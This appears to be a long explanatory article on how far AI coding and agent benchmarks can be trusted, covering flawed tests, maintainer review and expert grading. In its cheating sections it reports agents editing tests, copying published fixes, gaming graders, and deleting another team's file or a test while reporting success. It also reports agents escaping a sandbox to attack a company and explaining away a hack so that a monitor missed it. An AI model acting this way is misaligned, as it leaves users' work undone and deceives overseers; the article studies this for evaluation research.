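Researchers have tried to measure how often tests accept wrong fixes by adding more tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues' UTBoost (2025) used a language model to write extra test cases for SWE-bench. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, first writes tests for code that the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass all the tests so far, and writes further tests to catch them.

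SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 251 of Verified's 500 tasks, about 25 times as many as UTBoost. Its tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted (2,184 of 11,041). The scores of the top five agents fell by 14.56 points on average, compared with 0.70 points under UTBoost's tests. A small drop under one set of extra tests therefore doesn't show that the original tests were adequate, since the extra tests may also be too weak. However, SWE-ABS's tests may have rejected some correct fixes, because a new test based on the reference solution can reject a reasonable alternative, as the scrolling example shows.

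### Correct fixes that fail

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests that reject correct fixes. They had two language models read each task's instructions and tests, without the gold patch, and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that some would fail. On 206 tasks where human reviews and agents' results already indicated the answer, this method flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests reject correct fixes and 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro.

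In one flagged task, the agent must stop Django from crashing when someone enters an extremely large year in a date form. The test requires the form to return the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. Django already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, but a fix that did the same here would fail the test.

The top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by having a model loosen the unfair requirements and rerunning the agents' failed patches. They accepted a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the gold patch and other previously passing patches still passed. Of 2,186 failed patches, 61% now passed.

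Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. This let 29% of the failed patches pass. Most of these passes came from five tasks, and in four of them the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are presumably wrong in the same way, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of correct fixes. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

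### How much the errors matter

SWE-ABS and Aggarwal and Hu both studied leading agents on Verified, so the error formula can give a rough estimate from their combined results. If the 11,041 accepted patches came from 30 agents, each agent passed about 368 of 500 tasks on average. SWE-ABS's tests would reject 73 of those 368 patches. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would accept about 45 more, the median gain among the top 30 agents. The average agent's corrected total is therefore 368 − 73 + 45 = 340.

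On these figures, p is 68%, f is 45/340, or 13%, and g is 73/160, or 46%. The false-pass rate is high because a strong agent gets few tasks wrong, so the 73 wrong fixes that passed are a large share of its errors. Both corrections probably overstate the problem, and some patches might fail one set of new tests and pass the other. Still, an average score can hide many wrong verdicts. The observed score of 73.6% is less than six points above the corrected 68%, although the tests misjudged 118 tasks, almost a quarter of the total.

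The effect on rankings depends on the change to the tests:

| Change | Effect on scores | Effect on the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's extra tests | Top five lose 0.70 points on average | Rank correlation with the original order 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS's extra tests | Top five lose 14.56 points on average | Rank correlation 0.82, and all 30 change places |
| Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests | Each agent gains at most 6.6 to 12 points | 28 change places, by up to 10 |

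A rank correlation of 1 means that the order did not change. UTBoost's result therefore supports the view that imperfect tests still rank agents correctly, but UTBoost changed the tests for only about 10 tasks. SWE-ABS made larger changes, and under its tests the leading agent fell to fifth place and another rose from 25th to 14th. Loosening the tests also gained each agent between 33 and 60 tasks, which suggests that false-fail rates differ between agents, as they did for A and B.

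The original order was not very reliable, however. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of agents at the top of the Verified leaderboard task by task and found no statistically clear difference within any pair. When agents are that close, any change to the tests will change their order, and a second run of the same tests might too.

Larger gaps between models are more likely to persist when the models receive hints. In the study of missing names, GPT 5.6 Luna solved several times as many SWE-bench Pro tasks as DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 from the problem description alone, and stayed well ahead with every kind of hint. The two weaker models were close. On a set of 131 tasks, DeepSeek led MiniMax by three tasks with no hints and trailed it by three when both received the details of the shared names.

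### Published audits and the use of imperfect tests

Leaderboards don't show these faults. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team around a model because a sales presentation lists its score on SWE-bench Verified as 70%. The director doesn't know that the model may have memorised some of the fixes, or that the tests enforce requirements the tasks never state.

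Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It should record:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- which names and other details the tests require without saying so
- what the evaluators did to prevent leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a separate score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

OpenAI published the overall findings of its audits but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't check those verdicts or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed. Aggarwal and Hu, by contrast, released their data and code.

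Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks, such as "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5. A company could provide an audit trail without publishing the tasks by reporting how many it reviewed, what faults it found and how the score changed after it removed them.

Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a warning about memorisation alongside the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and that Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7. Without a second score, readers can't tell from such a warning how much to discount the first.

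Imperfect tests can still be worth keeping. An unchanged benchmark allows comparisons over time, whereas a score on the 642 repaired Pro tasks is not comparable with one on the original 731. Test errors could not plausibly explain the rise on SWE-bench from Claude 2's 1.96% to the scores of current agents, even if the last few points mean little. Replacements have faults too, such as the vague instructions in DeepSWE.

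Dan and colleagues similarly argue that tests are still useful when the best agents have nearly mastered them. Many companies use cheaper models, whose scores on the repaired tasks still differ. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, solved 87.2% and Kimi K3 solved 97.5%. Agents with similar scores can be compared on cost or speed instead. A developer can also run the tests after every change to a product and investigate any failure on a task that all recent agents solve.

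These uses depend on differences between scores. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation partly because it uses benchmark results to decide whether a model is safe to release, which requires knowing what the model can actually do. A company deciding whether to let an agent fix bugs unaided similarly needs to know p, but if f and g are unknown, the observed pass rate could be well above or below p.

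## Passing without doing the task

Some false passes happen when an agent tries to do the task but makes a mistake that the tests miss. Others require no real attempt, because the grader also accepts something easier. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks for such loopholes. Seven had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

### A checklist for benchmarks

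Zhu and colleagues based their checklist on a study of 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, and on faults that other researchers had reported. The first part of the checklist covers task validity, for example whether an agent can reach the answers or the grading files. The second covers outcome validity, and its questions depend on the type of grader. A grader that searches a reply for a phrase must not pass an agent that lists every possible answer, and one that runs code needs inputs that would expose a mistake. The third part covers what a benchmark's developers disclose about its flaws and margin of error.

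The researchers then ran experiments to see how far particular flaws could distort scores. The codes are the checklist's own:

| Benchmark | Requirement that it broke | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Guessing or doing nothing must not produce the correct result (O.b.3, O.g.3) | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks |
| τ-bench | Listing every possible answer must not earn a pass (O.b.2) | An agent that does so passes 40% of airline tasks |
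| SWE-Lancer | The agent must have no access to the answers or tests (T.5) | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Test inputs must cover edge cases and relevant variations (O.e.1, O.e.2) | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader must look for the states that success produces (O.g.1) | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld | The test environment must not change after release (T.6) | 28 points too low in one section |

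The do-nothing agent, which gets credit for requests that the airline should refuse, passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Its airline score beats GPT-4o's 35% in τ-bench's first results. It looks even better on reliability because it passes the same tasks every time. Its pass^k is 38% for every k, while an ordinary agent's falls as k rises. An airline score of about 38% is therefore no evidence of ability. Subtracting 38 points from every airline score would be wrong, though, because a good agent earns those passes by recognising that it should refuse.

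τ-bench accepts any required text wherever it appears in the agent's messages. An agent that copies out the whole database therefore passes a few more tasks, which raises its scores to 40% for the airline and 9.6% for the shop. A real shop whose agent did this would have leaked every customer's details.

A model judge can be just as lenient. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites, is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. The judge accepted one agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

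KernelBench asks agents to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The grader ran each kernel and a trusted version on the same random inputs and compared the results. It varied the numbers but not the size of the data or its arrangement in memory, so a kernel that failed on other arrangements could still pass. For some functions, random numbers test almost nothing. One function subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If every input is below 2, the right answer is always zero, so a program that returns zero without reading its input would pass.

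Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests to expose them. They checked those tests by hand, then ran them on all the kernels from an earlier study and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. An agent may write a faulty kernel without trying to cheat, so this figure measures how weak the tests were and is little evidence of cheating.

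SWE-Lancer tests agents on freelance software jobs, each with a dollar value. Agents could alter its grading files, so an agent could have scored 100%, and been credited with the full dollar value of the jobs, without completing any of them. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this flaw but do not report that any published score depended on it.

The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader checked the database's log for a certain command, which could appear there even if the database never ran it. An agent could therefore pass without a working attack. Another attack required the agent to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a fault, and they found that agents could contact the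 server directly, without going through the application. Correcting the first check removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points, and closing off the server reduced success rates by 10%. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

Benchmark flaws can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, and 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks broke when live websites changed.

### Copying a published solution

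Zhu and colleagues mostly built simple agents to demonstrate these flaws, but capable agents also find shortcuts without being asked to. On SWE-bench Pro, some models copied the correct fix from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Evaluators can prevent this by removing the later history, because the agent looks up the fix during the test instead of remembering it from training.

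Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026 because of this copying. In its Coding Agent Index, GPT-5.5 in Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. Copying by rival models could explain part of this gap, but the two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the new ranking can't show how many passes were copies.

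NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for a kind of cheating in which an agent solves a task with information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates.

Estimates of how often agents cheat vary widely. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 hacking exercises to 22 models under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but cheated in 37.1% of those passes, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. They therefore passed without cheating in 26.1% of runs (41.5% × (1 − 0.371)). Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

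The two estimates are not directly comparable because NIST counted all logs, including those of failed attempts, and used old data that evaluators had collected for other purposes. Even so, the difference is large enough that a low rate of cheating in one audit is weak evidence about other models or setups.

### Tasks with no honest solution

When an agent passes an ordinary task, an evaluator has to work out whether it cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks that an agent could not pass honestly. They used a language model to alter the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, so that the tests contradicted the instructions.

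Suppose an agent has to write the `total` function and one test uses a basket worth $60. A "one-off" version of the task changes the expected total in this test to $61. A "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another with an expected total of $61 for the same basket. Agents had instructions to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. They could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate, and the ideal score is 0%.

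The researchers discarded altered SWE-bench tasks that the original fix or an empty patch could pass. They kept 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

These rates don't measure how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. Agents could also see and edit the tests, which SWE-bench normally hides, and they could submit several attempts and learn which tests had failed. Across all the models, allowing repeated attempts with this feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

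Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on some tasks than on others. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under the strictest ones. The strictest instructions made no significant difference to its scores on normal tasks. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%.

Allowing agents to stop and ask for a human worked better there. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Counting unaided completions can therefore discourage good behaviour, because an agent can pass by gaming the tests but gets no credit for reporting a contradictory task and asking for help.

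### Cheating rates in late 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A grader that measured only free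 space would have passed the agent.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar rates may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is not. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but that AI developers also pay Gray Swan for private evaluations.

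Such tests examine agents one at a time, but agents in teams can learn shortcuts from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An evaluator who catches one agent cheating therefore needs to remove its work from the record that the others can read.

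### Shortcuts that nobody prohibited

Calling a shortcut cheating may seem unfair if the instructions did not forbid it. A sensible programmer searches for an existing solution before writing a new one, and Kouremetis's ordinary instructions did not forbid searching. If a company that maintains its own copy of Django asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent finds the official fix and applies it correctly, the company has what it wanted.

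A benchmark evaluator wants to know whether the agent could fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Copying the official fix doesn't show this, even if the agent has broken no rule. The pass lacks task validity, and the evaluator should discount it without blaming the agent. Permission makes no difference when the shortcut leaves the work undone, as when an agent alters the tests and the user still has the bug.

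Some cases are hard to classify. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, the altered test contradicted how Python copies an object. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected the test and added a comment explaining why. The instructions had forbidden editing the tests, so this counts as cheating, but many programmers would call it repairing a faulty test. The Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests, so their cheating rates may include other repairs of this kind. The same defence doesn't apply to another task, in which GPT-5 wrote code whose only purpose was to satisfy two contradictory checks at once.

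Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating ML for Science* that unclear rules can also lead an agent to game a test without intending to deceive. They asked agents to improve published scientific models using the original researchers' code. In a pilot, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test data. Many of the original projects had never clearly defined how to calculate the score or which data to keep for testing.

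Unclear rules don't fully explain the cheating, however, because it continued when the rules were clear. Kouremetis told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, then tried a stricter version that listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more because of the instructions. Web searches became less common, but models more often probed the software that ran the test.

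The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) largely meets the objection by counting an action as cheating only if it goes outside the scope of the task or the rules explicitly prohibit it. All five models in its hacking tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out, so it had evidently registered the rule in those cases.

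### Why better agents may find more gaps

Exploiting a gap in a grader takes the same skills as the task itself, because an agent has to notice the gap and work out how to use it. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, and models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of the code, which takes longer to gain on a hard task.

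An agent that can find a gap won't necessarily use it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, and in Gray Swan's tests some of the strongest models have the lowest cheating rates. Training and instructions evidently affect how likely a model is to cheat. Training can also encourage cheating if it rewards passing flawed tests.

A lower rate of cheating does not necessarily make agents safer. AISI warns that even if the rate stays the same, more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect and do more harm. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scoring program.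 Less capable agents that were just as inclined to cheat would probably not have escaped.

### Closing the gaps

The most direct remedy is to keep the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini hid the tests, agents almost stopped cheating, but they also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. It also prevented the Claude models' usual method of cheating, which was to edit the tests, but not other methods, such as writing code that detects a particular test and returns the expected answer.

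Hidden tests also reveal when an agent has prepared only for the examples it saw. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written description. Each builder could practise on two example cases, and the researchers then tested its product on six new ones. Builders that had reached at least 90 out of 100 on the examples delivered products that averaged 9.9 on the new cases. The new cases covered requirements that the examples left out, so not all of the drop is cheating, but the description did state those requirements. A user who had tried only the two examples would have accepted the product.

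The easiest check is to run one agent that does nothing and another that gives every possible answer. If either scores well above zero, some of the tasks need repair. The checklist includes publishing these scores, but Zhu and colleagues judged that only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, had done so. GAIA tests general assistants, and its developers reported how a plain search engine performed. These baselines can't reveal a loophole that takes skill to find.

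For those gaps, evaluators have to read the record of the agent's actions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the collection.

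People can't read every log, and models that read logs for them miss many cases of cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had to make Django use a new name for a database setting, while the altered test required the old one. It wrote code that gave the old name priority and said this was for compatibility with existing systems, and the monitor accepted the explanation. NIST had people confirm every case of cheating it reported, which removes false accusations but can't recover the cases its software missed. Because some cheating goes undetected, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

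Combining several safeguards can work well. After their pilot, researchers who tested agents on scientific models cleaned up the projects and withheld the test data. They had one separate agent calculate the scores and another audit each run for signs of cheating. The auditors flagged none of the new runs. They were able to detect cheating, since auditors from three model families caught every known case when they read the pilot runs. The safeguards took substantial human effort because people had to reproduce every published result before the agents started.

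The same checks are useful after a company puts an agent to work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent asked to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it could not convert, then reported the job as complete. The remaining tests could all have passed, and only the session record showed that one was missing.

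## Expert review of work that passed

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes fair tests without cheating. They have to maintain the code afterwards, so they care how a change is written as well as what it does. In March 2026, METR reported how often maintainers would merge AI patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests.

### METR's study of maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 patches had passed the hidden tests.

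The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state before each fix. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. They saw several patches for the same issue, but never two in the same batch, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for an issue.

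Maintainers disagree, and a strict reviewer might reject even good work. METR therefore mixed in 47 gold patches, the human fixes that these projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this rate as the ceiling and divides every acceptance rate by it, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and passes the tests on 60, and maintainers accept 25 of those 60 patches. The raw gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate is 35 points. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 adjusts it to 37%, which narrows the gap to 23 points. METR's real averages are similar, with a raw gap of 34.9 points and an adjusted gap of 24.2.

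The adjustment uses the earlier error formula, with a maintainer as the grader. If maintainers wrongly reject a share f of good patches and never accept a bad one, the true rate is p = observed/(1 − f), where f is 32% according to METR's baseline. But maintainers probably accept some bad patches, which would make p lower than METR's figure and the gap wider. They may also have recognised some gold patches, since their own projects contain them. That would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse than they are.

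The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 81%, which would give gaps of 15 to 29 points in the example above. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. There is a gap across the whole range, but "about half of passing patches" is a better summary than any figure with a decimal point.

Many of the rejected gold patches were nearly good enough. The maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards a mergeable state, and about 85% of the gold patches scored 80% or higher. When METR reran the analysis counting any patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half their test scores, so maintainers' objections to minor details don't fully explain the gap.

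### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had a bug in the fix, and some broke other code. These are ordinary false passes that better tests could have caught. Other patches worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's standards. The hidden tests are not designed to check for either problem.

The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 got patches accepted hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet. Fewer of its patches failed the tests and more failed only on quality, but a maintainer's pass-or-fail verdict doesn't capture that progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

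The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. But METR also made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect in a pull request. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that usually run on a new pull request, and had to rely on METR's statement that the patch had passed its tests.

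An earlier METR comparison had fewer safeguards. It covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code, knowing that an AI had written it. Its tasks were also much larger. Human fixes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results can't be combined.

### Whether the gap is growing

The adjusted gap of 24.2 points has a standard error of 2.7, which puts it between about 19 and 30 points. It appears in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

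METR also estimated that maintainers' acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean that test scores overstate progress as well as ability. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. The estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that led the field when they came out. In scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence on these trends weak, and it comes from only five models released over a year and a half.

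### One false fail in 27

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed.

The two samples are quite different. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, while METR's 31 patches turned up during a pilot and a later check and were not selected to be representative. The patches came from only three projects, which do not include pylint or SymPy, the sources of two of OpenAI's clearest examples.

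The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject some correct fix, while METR's maintainers asked whether the tests had rejected a correct fix by the agent. A maintainer would reject a wrong patch however unfair the tests were, so METR's method misses most unfair tests. It can reveal one only when an agent happens to write a good patch that fails it.

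Even taken at face value, one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%, so it does not contradict OpenAI's minimum of 16% for the whole benchmark. But Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that only 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were flawed looks wrong.

More false fails would narrow METR's gap but not close it. If maintainers would have accepted 4 of the 40 patches that failed the tests in the 100-task example, the adjusted acceptance rate would rise from 37% to 43%, still 17 points below the test score.

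### Merge standards for newer models

The newest model METR tested dates from 2025. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) study a similar question with later models. They work at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. They had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write 150 tasks and define what they would merge. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours.

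The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Some checks go beyond ordinary hidden tests:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes on broken code checks nothing.
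- It limits which files the agent may change and how much it may add.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct patch doesn't fail over a name, as happened with pylint.
- A language model also judges style against the maintainer's written criteria.

One task asks the agent to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of a multi-line warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current behaviour could catch the fault. The maintainer made it a blocker because if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the file will contain only the first line of the warning.

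In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on a second version of the test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The models ran at different effort settings, so their ranking is less certain than the general level of their scores.

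These scores suggest that patches from the best current models still often fall short of what maintainers want. Unlike in METR's study, the maintainers wrote down their standards beforehand and did not read the patches. The published scores also include no human baseline like METR's 68%, so it is unclear how far 49.1% is below professional work.

### GDPval

Much office work has no hidden tests and no final record to compare. No program can tell whether a slide deck is persuasive or a legal memo is sound, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used expert judgement directly.

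The OpenAI researchers chose 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

Other experts in the same occupation judge each model's work on a subset of 220 tasks. They receive the request and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the human's. Each model attempts each task three times and three experts judge each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each comparison takes over an hour.

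Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, with 47.6% wins or ties. It excelled at layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Opus 4.1's lead and a test with GPT-5 both illustrate that experts who judge a whole document also judge its appearance. When the researchers told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared. Its win rate rose by five points, although the model had no additional knowledge of the work.

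The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, that is the rate expected if each expert independently picked the better piece about 82% of the time. Such errors pull a head-to-head score towards 50%, so a model whose work was truly better in 30% of cases would appear to win about 37%. In METR's study, by contrast, inconsistent judgments by maintainers mostly lowered the models' scores, which is why METR needed its baseline. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models tended to use long dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

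GDPval's tasks also come with everything the model needs to know. In a real office, a worker might spend much of the seven hours finding out what the boss wants. GDPval reports that models performed worse when given less context.

Opus 4.1 is now several generations old, and expert grading is too expensive to repeat for every release. A derived test called GDPval-AA instead gives models Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1,861 for Claude Opus 5, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These ratings don't measure how either model compares with a human professional, which was the purpose of the original test.

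Ranking models by preference and by requirements met can also give different results. Franzen reports that on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Claude Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons by 1,800 to 1,785, while Fable more often meets the written requirements. A 15-point lead is close to even odds, but a customer who checks specific requirements could reasonably buy a different model from one who goes by general impression.

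### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval's experts choose between two pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is harder to pass because a client would have to accept the AI's work as a finished job. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

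For each project, three reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether the agent's files meet the client's brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Projects that depend on talking to the client are excluded, as is work whose results take a long time to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results.

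| Model | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Scale Labs, at launch in 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Scale Labs, July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Scale Labs, July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Scale Labs, later in 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Scale Labs, later in 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic, November 2026 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's comparison of models, quoted in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only one project, which could be due to chance. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is far too large to be chance, but not all of it is due to better models. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July they had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it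 accepted it or the money ran out.

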